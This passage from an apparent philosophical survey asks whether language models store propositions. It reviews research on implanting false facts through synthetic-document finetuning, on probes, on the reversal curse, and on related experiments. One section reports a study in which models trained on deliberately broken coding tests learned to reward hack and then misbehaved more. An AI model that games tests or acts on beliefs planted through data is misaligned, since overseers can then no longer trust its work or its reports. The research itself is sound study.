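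The third method, synthetic document finetuning, trains a model on many machine-written documents that treat the chosen proposition as true. A language model lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, proposes specific documents of each type, writes them, then critiques and revises them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents per fact, about 20 million tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They put a fixed marker at the top of each synthetic document and did not train the model to predict it. Without the web pages and the marker, models tended to mention the implanted fact where it was irrelevant. For example, a model that had learned a false story about a drug's approval mentioned the drug when advising a novelist.

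### From a cake to a maintenance budget

One of the false facts is that cakes normally bake at 450°F (232°C) rather than 350°F (177°C). Asking for the right temperature tests little more than recitation, so the tests of generality become less direct in stages.

1. **A practical task.** The model has to write code for a smart oven, or build a web page with a recipe. If it uses the implanted fact, the higher temperature should turn up in the code.
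2. **A consequence.** A user asks about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries. The question doesn't mention the fact, but hotter ovens should call for stricter rules.
3. **A rough estimate.** A user asks what bakeries should budget for maintaining their equipment. The fact matters only through several steps: hotter ovens wear out sooner, so bakeries must repair or replace them more often, which costs more.

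Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. By this measure, prompting and document training both worked for most false facts, though less well for egregious ones. Some effects extended to distantly related questions. For example, a model that had learned the false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

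Mechanistic editing usually failed. In one case the researchers implanted an invented theory that financial traders unconsciously favour prices related by Fibonacci ratios. They then asked the models whether a master's programme in finance should require psychology courses. The prompted model and the document-trained model recommended the courses and cited the invented research. The edited model listed ordinary arguments for each side and did not use the theory.

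The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which changes associations between one subject and one object. Slocum and colleagues struggled to turn a whole story into such pairs. Short claims lost their connection to one another, and longer ones blurred the representation of the subject that the method has to edit. Adding more rewordings did not reliably help. Document training still worked when they restricted it to rank-one updates, as long as the model went through the documents ten times instead of once, so the small size of the edit is probably not the main problem.

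The variety of the documents did matter. When the researchers instead trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of the description, it answered direct questions about as well but was much worse at applying the fact elsewhere. Paraphrases had been enough to affect behaviour somewhat in the earlier experiments with invented chatbots, but here the model seems to have needed examples of how the fact connects with other subjects. This makes its success at oven code less surprising, since some of the training documents may have been close to the test questions. The more remote estimates are harder to explain this way.

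The results for events after the cutoff are also less impressive than they look, because the unedited model often preferred the false version too. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so it seemed more likely that these events had not happened.

### Doubt, debate and new evidence

Prompting and document training differed more clearly when the researchers challenged the model. In one test, a system prompt told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer according to what it "actually" believed. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact. In a third, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the fact over four turns.

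When challenged, prompted models often abandoned the false fact. Document-trained models mostly maintained it, except when it was egregious, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent of it. One false fact was that Kansas voters had approved a constitutional amendment on abortion in 2022, which they had rejected. When warned about finetuning on false information, the prompted model gave the real result, whereas the document-trained model repeated the invented one, including its margin of 52% to 48%.

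Reasoning at greater length did little to dislodge the implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and had it write up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning before each answer. It switched between accepting and rejecting the implanted fact in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about cakes, it wrote that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. The researchers suggest that current training may give models no reason to question their firm beliefs.

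Evidence dislodged implanted beliefs more effectively than argument did. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, document-trained models largely abandoned the implanted fact. But a search result supporting the falsehood moved the unedited model about as far in the other direction, so the reversal is better evidence of how models treat search results than of weak implantation. A robust belief should also resemble genuine knowledge, which does not resist all correction. A person who read a reliable report that she was wrong about the Kansas vote ought to change her mind.

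### What probes find inside

To measure internal resemblance, Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes on general-knowledge questions unrelated to the implanted facts. They then gave the probes two statements about each fact, one matching the false version and one the true version. An implanted fact passed only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false.

Most facts passed after document training, except the most egregious ones. Since the key came from other subjects, this is the sort of evidence that clause (a) requires. However, most facts also passed after prompting, even though prompted models readily abandoned them. The probe therefore doesn't distinguish a proposition that a model accepts temporarily from one that it will maintain when challenged.

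The researchers also ran a stricter test of whether any single direction in the activations could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted to the test set. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. Without the implanted truths, a probe could have succeeded just by detecting anything the model had learned from synthetic documents.

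This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the document-trained facts about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. So although subtle facts stood up well to argument, they remained distinguishable inside the model.

The model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a fact just because a probe can distinguish it. The researchers found that the probe relied on some features related to hypothetical scenarios, which would fit disbelief, and others related to how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may partly have picked up their style.

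### A belief that did not steer later learning

Jose and Stastny used the same method to test whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns next, which these measures don't cover. Models that learn to cheat on flawed coding tests can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers can largely prevent this through inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in its training prompts that cheating is acceptable there. Jose and Stastny asked whether a belief implanted beforehand could have the same effect.

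Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model then endorsed this view on every behavioural measure, whether it was questioned directly, given related tasks, or challenged in a debate. It also judged examples of its own cheating more favourably than the original model did.

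The researchers next trained the models by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems. They had made the tests wrong, so that a correct program would fail, but had left ways to pass by cheating. Models with and without the documents learned to cheat nearly every time. The researchers then measured misconduct in various simulated conversations and workplace situations, and combined the results into one score per training run, with higher scores for worse behaviour.

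The four runs with the documents scored from 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without them from 0.25 to 0.36, so the documents had apparently made the problem worse. Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, the actual division gives the largest difference. If the documents had no effect, the chance of this would be 1 in 126, or about 0.008. Part of the difference existed before the reinforcement learning, because document training alone had increased misconduct on one of the evaluations. But the gap remained when Jose and Stastny left that evaluation out.

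They then ran a positive control to check that document training could influence later learning at all. They trained a model on about 19,000 documents that described AI systems that reward hack as favouring consequentialist answers to moral questions, meaning answers that judge an action by its results. After the model learned to cheat, it gave clearly more consequentialist answers. Neither the documents alone nor the cheating alone had produced a substantial increase.

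Jose and Stastny use these two results to distinguish between adding an association and overriding one. The original model had no strong link between reward hacking and consequentialism, so the documents could create one. But it probably already linked reward hacking to general misconduct, based on far more pretraining text than the documents contained. On this explanation, the documents changed what the model said about reward hacking but left that link in place, and may have strengthened it by discussing the subject so much.

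They admit the distinction is a simplification. The unsuccessful documents also added an association between reward hacking and helpfulness. The two sets differed in other ways too, such as how diffuse the target idea was. The experiments used one model and one set of coding problems, and larger or more specific collections of documents might work better.

The model may still have believed what it said, because the way a network generalises from reinforcement learning may not depend on its beliefs, just as a blink does not. Jose and Stastny partly answer this objection by showing that the same idea does affect this learning when it is in the prompt. But the prompt is present every time the model writes a cheating program, whereas a stored belief may not be active then. Comparing the model's activations while it cheats, first with the prompt and then after training on the documents, would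 help to decide between these explanations.

The belief that reward hacking is acceptable also differs from the belief that cakes bake at 450°F because it is at least partly a value judgement. Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated factual beliefs and warned that their results might not extend to normative ones.

### False facts supplied in the prompt

Document training requires a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe whatever fact they gave it. They trained it on documents covering up to 10,000 false facts, and put each document's fact in a labelled slot in the prompt before the document. Afterwards, they put an unfamiliar false fact in the slot and used the model as a normal chatbot.

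The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without naming the prompt as the fact's source. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. In one example, the slot contained the claim that Bill Gates had founded Apple in 1995. When asked how old Apple was, the model wrote that it remembered this founding date and answered 28, taking the year to be 2023.

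The sentence in the slot, like a language agent's written memory, can be shown to satisfy clause (a) without a probe. The experiment doesn't show what form the rest of the model's knowledge about Apple takes in its weights.

The facts in the slot did not behave entirely like genuine knowledge. After two rebuttals, the trained model still held to the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with under 1% for the original model, but models trained on documents about that one fact held to it more often. In practical tasks, the trained model's responses often cited the prompt as the source. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt.

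Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief in the activations. They applied the Jacobian lens to the end of the slot and counted how many of the lens's top ten tokens were words such as "false" or "wrong". The table gives the average count over the middle layers of Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Fact in the slot | Average count |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
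| Trained on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the slot | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the slot | False | 0.013 |

The two middle rows are good evidence for ordinary document training, because the model no longer registered the implanted fact as false but still registered other falsehoods. The bottom rows are harder to interpret, because training the model to believe the slot also weakened the signal for false statements elsewhere in the prompt. The count also did not predict which facts this model would abandon when challenged.

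Training models on documents about one false fact also made them assign higher probabilities to invented things being real, a side effect that belief depth does not measure. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave the invented things an average probability of 0.8% of being real. The average was 34% after training on documents about one false fact, and 12% for the model trained on thousands of facts in the slot.

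### Whether the measures show belief

Language models judge most of these tests, and Slocum's team used Claude Sonnet 4 as both the judge and the debate opponent. They also discarded answers that the judge found ambiguous. If 40 answers out of 100 fit the false fact, 10 fit the true one and 50 fit neither clearly, the reported rate would be 80%, although only 40% of all the answers fit the false fact. Sutradhar and Roger avoid this inflation by counting every question, and they checked a sample of the judge's decisions by hand.

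A judge that was too lenient or too strict could explain a difference between two models only if it treated their answers differently, for instance because one model wrote more confidently. The probe results don't depend on a judge. Training a model on the measure itself is a more serious danger. Sutradhar and Roger did this in a further experiment, using reinforcement learning to reward responses that acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt. The belief rate rose, but they caution that the model may only have learned not to mention its source.

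The model may also be playing the role of someone who believes the fact. Smith and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team that studied deception detectors, argue that document training does not remove this worry, because researchers still have to check whether the training worked and have only the methods they would use on any other model.

Slocum's team tried to distinguish belief from pretence by instructing the unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true. The model kept up the pretence well on direct questions. But when they asked it to examine its own reasoning, or put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, it returned to the truth much more often than document-trained models did. This is evidence against simple role-play as the explanation for the document-trained models' behaviour on the subtle facts and those about events before the cutoff.

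A second set of experiments varied the training. Labelling every document as false weakened the implanted belief only for egregious facts. But when the researchers trained the model on conversations in which it was told to pretend, and then removed the instructions, it did not hold the belief at all. Training on a falsehood can therefore produce pretence, but the usual documents seem to produce something else. No behavioural test could rule out that the model has learned a role it never leaves, but a role that governed every answer, even when it conflicted with the model's other aims, would be hard to tell apart from a belief.

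Beliefs that vary with context are a bigger problem for Smith's hypothesis. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Smith and colleagues found that a prompt can change even what a model says about itself. When Google's Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to convince it otherwise, but this was not the case when it was told to *pretend* to be Qwen.

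Like other interpretationists, they hold that a system has a belief to the extent that ascribing it helps predict the system's behaviour. On this view, the model believes the false law of gravity to some degree, and there need not be any further fact about what it "really" believes. The view also allows for beliefs whose content is not fully settled. Someone who says she left her keycard at home may have no definite belief about which room it is in. Jose and Stastny's model may likewise have believed that reward hacking is useful to developers without believing that an AI system which does it is well behaved. That would make its later misconduct less surprising.

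Smith's hypothesis is that a particular ingredient produces the behaviour, so successful prediction is not enough to establish it. If a model solves a problem with one law of gravity and criticises a text using another, it may store both and use whichever the prompt makes active, or it may store one and override it in some tasks. An experimenter could find the state that represents the inverse cube law while the model solves a problem, alter it, and see whether the solution changes, then do the same while the model criticises the text. If only the solution changed, the two tasks would depend on different states.

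## Knowledge that does not guide behaviour, and behaviour without stored propositions

Language models often seem to know something without acting on it. Philosophers and roboticists have also described systems that act as if they knew something, though no part of them represents it. Both kinds of case test Smith's claims that every intelligent process has stored propositions and that these are essential to its behaviour.

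Under clause (b), when a system shows its knowledge in behaviour, the stored proposition helped to cause that behaviour and was essential to it. The clause does not require a stored proposition to always produce the matching behaviour, so a model that knows a fact and fails to use it is not by itself a counterexample. It would be one if it used the fact while the part of the model that observers interpret as the fact played no role. Failures to use a fact are still informative, because they can reveal that the model stored something less than the proposition. Behaviour produced without a stored proposition threatens the hypothesis more directly.

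### Facts that a model can recite but not retrieve

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The researchers then finetuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested them on the other half. The training data included the biographies of the people in the test but no questions about them.

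Models trained on one biography per person could complete the biographies almost perfectly, but they answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the biographies. Larger models trained on each biography 1,350 times still failed. Varying the text of the biographies improved the models' answers far more than repeating it.

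| What the model read about each person | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7 |
| Five biographies in different words, with the facts in the same order | 41 |
| One wording, with the sentences in five different orders | 70 |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6 |

Probes suggest why. When the model was trained on one biography per person, a probe on its activations at Anya's name predicted her employer with only about 2% accuracy. Accuracy stayed near that level until the word just before the employer, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned that this specific sequence of dates and places leads to this employer. When the model was trained on five varied biographies per person, a probe could predict all six facts before the text stated any of them.

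This failure does not count against clause (b), because the model had not stored the proposition that Anya works for this company. Her name activated nothing that could be interpreted as that proposition. The model had stored something closer to a line in the print-rule program, which serves a single task, in this case continuing one piece of text. It would therefore have been wrong to credit the model with the knowledge because it could recite the biography.

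Two models trained on the same text can differ in whether they can use a fact from it or only recite it. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, a model trained on only one biography per person correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. Varying some people's biographies also improved answers about people whose biographies were not varied.

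These models were tiny, and ordinary training text repeats well-known facts in many wordings, so the problem probably affects mainly obscure facts. A milder form persists in recent models. In 2026 experiments by Elhelo and colleagues, OLMo-3-7B often could not produce a fact in one question format when it could already produce it in another.

### The reversal curse

The proposition that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* is the same whether a sentence mentions the composer or the work first, and a single line of Prolog would answer questions about either. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often learn such a fact in one direction only.

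They finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, each paraphrased 30 times with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model supplied the right name for 96.7% of descriptions but the right description for only 0.1% of names. When the name came first, it supplied the right description for 50% of names but the right name for 0% of descriptions. Wording alone does not explain the failure, because in this last test the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set.

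The asymmetry is weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, in 79% of cases. Given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33%, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative, because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data and its later training may have made it less likely to discuss private individuals. But Llama-1 models without such later training were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

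Models can reverse a fact when the prompt contains it, so the difficulty lies in storing or retrieving the fact rather than in making the inference.

A defender of the hypothesis could compare the model to a printed phone book. Each entry records one fact, but it is easy to find someone's number and very hard to find whose number 555-0142 is. Correcting an entry changes the answer in both directions, so if the comparison holds, editing a fact stored in the model should do the same. When Meng and colleagues edited what GPT-2 XL had stored about the Space Needle, the answer changed in only one direction. This suggests two one-way records rather than one record that is hard to look up in reverse, though the evidence is weak because an edit can override the original record without changing it.

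If the records are one-way, calling them propositions overstates what they contain. It would be more accurate to say that each one records that a particular name follows a particular description. The reversal curse is therefore mainly a problem for clause (a), because the one-way records may still cause the answers that the model does give.

The reversal curse is not inevitable in language models. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test on which Llama scored 0%. A different finetuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names kept intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

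GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama-1 are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how often a model released in 2026 fails. A newer model that reasons in writing could also work around the problem by listing actors, recalling each one's mother and stopping at the right name. Its correct answer would make it harder to tell that it still stores the link only from actor to mother.

### Concepts that models define correctly and misapply

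A person who can explain what a haiku is can normally recognise one, and teachers rely on this when they set exams. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) make this assumption explicit in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns 1 to whatever fits the concept and 0 to everything else, and write f\* for the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions, S, such that if a human's f agrees with f\* on S, it agrees with f\* everywhere.

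Keystones work for people because people misunderstand in regular ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku she writes. A model's misunderstandings may not be so regular. A model has potemkin understanding, named after Potemkin villages, which were only façades, if its f agrees with f\* on S but not elsewhere.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly in 94.2% of cases. For concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed 40% of the time both when producing an example that met certain conditions and when editing one. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether something was an example, which was published as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB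 rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme.

One objection is that people might fail these tasks too. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but scores from people who took the same test would be more convincing. Another objection is that giving a single definition is too weak a test of understanding. When they simulated stricter tests that also required several correct judgments, the models' later performance improved only modestly.

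The result fits Ryle's contrast between knowing that and knowing how. A definition is declarative knowledge, while finding a rhyme that also makes sense takes skill, and a model could have one without the other. It would be a more serious problem for Smith's hypothesis if the model used no single record of the concept across tasks. The researchers tested for this by asking each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking it in a separate conversation which of the two it had produced. On a scale where 1 again means guessing, GPT-4o's inconsistency was 0.64 and Claude 3.5's was 0.61. If one stored rule had governed both tasks, even a mistaken rule, the answers should have agreed.

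Models trained to reason at length were far more consistent, with scores of 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1. That suggests later models would do better on this test. In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. But o3-mini had a failure rate of 0.66 on that test, against 0.36 for Claude 3.5. The newest models in the study date from January 2025, so these rates do not measure the performance of models in 2026.

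Clause (b) is compatible with these results if one is careful about which behaviour shows which knowledge. The stored definition may well cause the model to define the concept correctly. But the results undermine the inference that if a model defines a concept correctly, it has a general proposition that guides everything else it does with that concept.

### Working out the right action and taking another

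The clearest case of a readable proposition that fails to guide behaviour comes from a gambling game. A player repeatedly presses one of several coloured buttons without knowing their average rewards. She has to decide when to keep pressing the best button so far and when to try another. A standard strategy, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often she presses it. She presses the button with the highest score. Untried buttons have the largest bonus, so she tries them early.

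Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, told Gemma2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 steps. In 87% of its written calculations, the model identified the right button. But after a correct calculation it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it was greedy, which means that it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64%.)

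A choice can count as greedy but not optimal only when the model has never tried the best button. Reluctance to try new buttons could therefore account for most of the gap by itself, and it would be counted again at every step of a game. Forcing the model to try every button at the start brought it close to the algorithm's performance. Reinforcement learning also increased exploration in the smaller versions of Gemma2, though not to the best level.

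The proposition can be found here without a probe because the model has just written it down, and the model's next tokens depend on the text so far. One might take this as a refutation of clause (b). A defender can reply that "the blue button has the highest score" does not by itself imply that the model should press blue. People who know that smoking is harmful may still smoke, and few would conclude that they lack this belief or that it never affects what they do.

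The reply is reasonable as long as the belief guides behaviour on other occasions, and there is some sign that it does. When the models could reason in writing, the two larger ones tried about 65% of the buttons in games with ten of them, compared with 25% when they had to answer immediately. Reasoning therefore affected what they did, but its conclusion may not have. An experimenter could test this by changing the scores in the model's text just before it chooses. If the choice never followed the altered scores, even in cases where the model had been choosing correctly, the written proposition would be readable but would not cause the choice, and clause (b) would be false of it.

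The experiment covered only small and medium-sized models. Schmied and colleagues expect larger ones to behave similarly but say that this needs testing.

### Answers that a probe detects and the model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models contain facts that their answers do not reveal. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. A linear probe, trained on other questions, then scored each answer from the model's activations after the model had read the question and that answer. Their measure of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right one scores higher.

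One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. Volvo's B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The scores are for Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability that the model writes it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
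| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. The model's probabilities order three of them correctly, so K is 0.375, while the probe orders all eight correctly. Across all questions, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the K of the best method using only the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

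The probe examined activations that arise only after the model is given the answer. When the model has only the question, no such state exists, so the result does not show a readable proposition failing to affect the model's output, though it looks that way. The result is closer to a person recognising an actor's name after failing to recall it. The weights evidently contain something that separates "Volvo Buses" from "BMW Group", in a form that helps the model recognise the answer but not produce it.

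Some of this knowledge shows in behaviour when the models are asked for it differently. When Gekhman and colleagues asked them whether a given answer was correct, the probability of "True" separated right from wrong answers better than the probability of writing each answer did. The probe separated them better still. To test clause (b), one would have to alter the state that the probe reads while the model is judging an answer. If the model's judgement stayed the same, the state would hold information that a probe can read but the model does not use, as Elazar's team found in BERT. Gekhman and colleagues did not test models with more than 9 billion weights because of the cost, and the three models they did test all date from 2024 or earlier.

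### The chess program and its queen

A system that shows knowledge without containing a matching proposition challenges the hypothesis more directly. A defender can reply that the system is not intelligent, or that it contains the proposition in some other form. Either reply may be correct, but a defender who is free to choose whichever one fits will never have to accept a counterexample. The standards for intelligence and for representation therefore have to be settled before anyone examines the system.

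In the 1970s, Dennett reported a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This description helps to predict the program's moves, but nothing in the program states it. The tendency could arise if the program gave higher scores to positions in which its pieces can reach more squares. A queen in the open can reach up to 27, more than any other piece, so the search would favour moves that bring the queen out. Changing the scoring rule would remove the tendency, although the rule does not mention queens.

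Jerry Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that the contents of a thinker's thoughts must be explicitly represented, while the rules by which it thinks may simply be built in. The chess program represents where the pieces stand, while the tendency belongs to the rules. Some such distinction is unavoidable. Lewis Carroll showed in an 1895 dialogue that if a reasoner needed a further premise to license each step of an argument, it would need another premise to license using that one, and so on without end. A stored proposition therefore has no effect without some process that is not itself a stored proposition, such as Prolog's search in the stored-fact program.

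The reply becomes empty if a defender calls a piece of knowledge a rule only after failing to find it represented. A defender can decide beforehand by using Pylyshyn's criterion, which is whether the behaviour changes with what the system believes. A player who stops bringing her queen out early when a coach explains the danger had a belief about queens. If a complete search of her brain found nothing that represented that belief, the result would count seriously against the hypothesis. The chess program cannot take in such an explanation, so its tendency is a poor candidate for a belief.

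### Robots that check instead of remembering

Brooks's group at MIT built robots to show how much a machine could do without a central store of facts. One of them, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's offices in the late 1980s. One part of Herbert found a can and drove the robot until the can was in front of the arm, but sent the arm no message that a can was there. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and extended the arm when they stopped turning. The hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers.

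Herbert's signal that its wheels had stopped is better read as "the wheels are not turning" than as "a can is within reach". An observer might say that Herbert knew a can was within reach, and a defender of the hypothesis could locate this knowledge in the signal, since the wheels normally stopped when the robot had reached a can. But the signal would be the same if someone held the robot still in an empty corridor, and no other part of Herbert used it to draw conclusions about cans. If a reliable link with a fact were enough to represent it, the bent metal strip in a thermostat would represent the proposition that the room is cold. The universal claim would then avoid counterexamples only because almost every machine satisfied it.

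A more plausible reply is that collecting cans does not take the sort of intelligence Smith had in mind. This reply is legitimate if it includes a standard that a robot could meet. One reasonable standard is dealing with things that are out of sight. Herbert did not need to remember where a can was because it could look again. Someone who wants to know where most Peruvians live cannot find out by looking around the room, so she has to use something retained from an earlier occasion. Brooks's robots show how much everyday competence is possible without stored facts of this sort, but they did not do the tasks that seem to need such facts most.

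### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that does talk about absent things. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour, and the machine stores them all. Whenever its partner types something, it finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as this one has and types the next line. For an hour, nobody could tell it from an intelligent speaker.

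The machine stores a great many sentences, including "Snow is white", but each is a reply to type at one point in one conversation, so changing an entry changes only that reply. In this respect the machine is a much larger version of the print-rule program. It would answer questions about snow, hedges and Peru, though no part of it would serve as a general record of those facts. If the machine is intelligent, then intelligence does not require stored propositions.

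Block thought the machine obviously has no intelligence, and used it as a counterexample to the view that behaving intelligently is enough to be intelligent. A defender of Smith can agree that the machine has no intelligence, but not simply because it lacks stored propositions, since that would make the universal claim true by definition. Block's own reason was that all the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers, who thought of every reply in advance. This leaves open whether a machine could work out its own replies without stored propositions.

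No one could build the machine. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words there are more than 10¹⁰⁷ strings of just 25 words, and even if only one in a billion billion made sense, the sensible ones would far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. The example therefore bears on whether stored propositions are essential in principle, but it does not affect Nilsson's argument from limited storage, which concerns what is possible in practice.

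### Addition by rotation

A small neural network can answer correctly without storing each answer. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 50 + 70 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They then used the trained network's weights and activations to work out how it computes its answers.

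1. It turns each number n into an angle, wn, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines these, using identities such as cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, to get the sine and cosine of the two angles together.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up the scores for several values of k.

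In a smaller example, with 5 in place of 113 and k = 1, each unit is a turn of 72°. Adding 3 and 4 means turning by 216° and then by 288°. The total is 504°, which is a full circle plus 144°, or two units. This matches the remainder when 7 is divided by 5. The answers 0 to 4 score −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81. With 113 and k = 1, the answers on either side of the right one would score 0.998, so the network needs several values of k, and it used five. Removing those five frequencies reduced its accuracy to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

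The network first memorised the training pairs and failed on the rest. The general method developed gradually, and the memorised answers then faded because the training procedure penalised large weights. The network ended up with no separate record that 50 + 70 gives 7, although its behaviour had earlier depended on something like such records.

A defender can reply that the network still has representations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the method as representing numbers as rotations, and an observer who knew the encoding could read the current sum from the activations. This reply works for what is active during a calculation, but it does not identify a standing proposition that states the rule for adding. The network seems to know that rule at most tacitly, in Davies's sense. If following a rule were enough to represent it, a falling stone would represent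 the law of gravity, and the hypothesis would be unfalsifiable.

This network depends on the frequencies, but the task does not require them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that other researchers found networks that do the same sums with a different algorithm, and networks that run several algorithms in parallel.

### Skills learned from procedural documents

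Language models might also do much of their reasoning with general methods instead of stored facts. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for evidence in the pretraining data of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model, they took 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the model's answers. Because they could not retrain the model without each document in turn, they used its gradients to estimate how counting a document slightly more in training would have changed the probability of the answer.

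For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, it appeared in 7.4% and 0% of cases, even though many of the intermediate results occurred elsewhere in the 5 million documents. A document that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others, even when the numbers differed, while the influential documents were different for each factual question. This shared influence was mostly absent for control questions that resembled the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. The documents that mattered for slopes often gave the method, as a formula or code.

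The researchers examined only a sample of the training text and ignored finetuning. They admit that the documents most important for reasoning might be so rare that the sample missed them, though they give good reasons to think this unlikely. They also do not claim that models never retrieve a memorised solution.

These results count against the idea that models answer such questions by retrieving stored answers. They are weaker evidence against stored propositions in general, because they concern where a skill came from, not the form in which the model holds it. In this study, a textbook sentence that defines slope as the change in y divided by the change in x counts as a procedural document, but it also expresses a proposition. A model might store that proposition and apply it to new numbers, or it might have a built-in routine like the one for addition.

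Models can gain procedural knowledge from data that contains no facts about the world. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learned language, code and mathematics better if they had first trained on abstract data generated by simple algorithms. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different types of such data improved different abilities. Whatever the models learned from this data, it was not a set of facts about the world.

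Smith's hypothesis allows for this. In his own example, something has to combine the structure about sunsets with the one about tea time, and that component may be entirely procedural. Procedural knowledge is a rival explanation only where it does what a stored proposition was supposed to do. One could test this for the slope formula by changing the model's weights so that it states the formula upside down. If it then also calculated slopes upside down and marked a pupil's correct answer as wrong, a single stored proposition would explain all three behaviours well. If it still calculated slopes correctly, it would not be using the formula it states.

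## Theorems that link representations to behaviour

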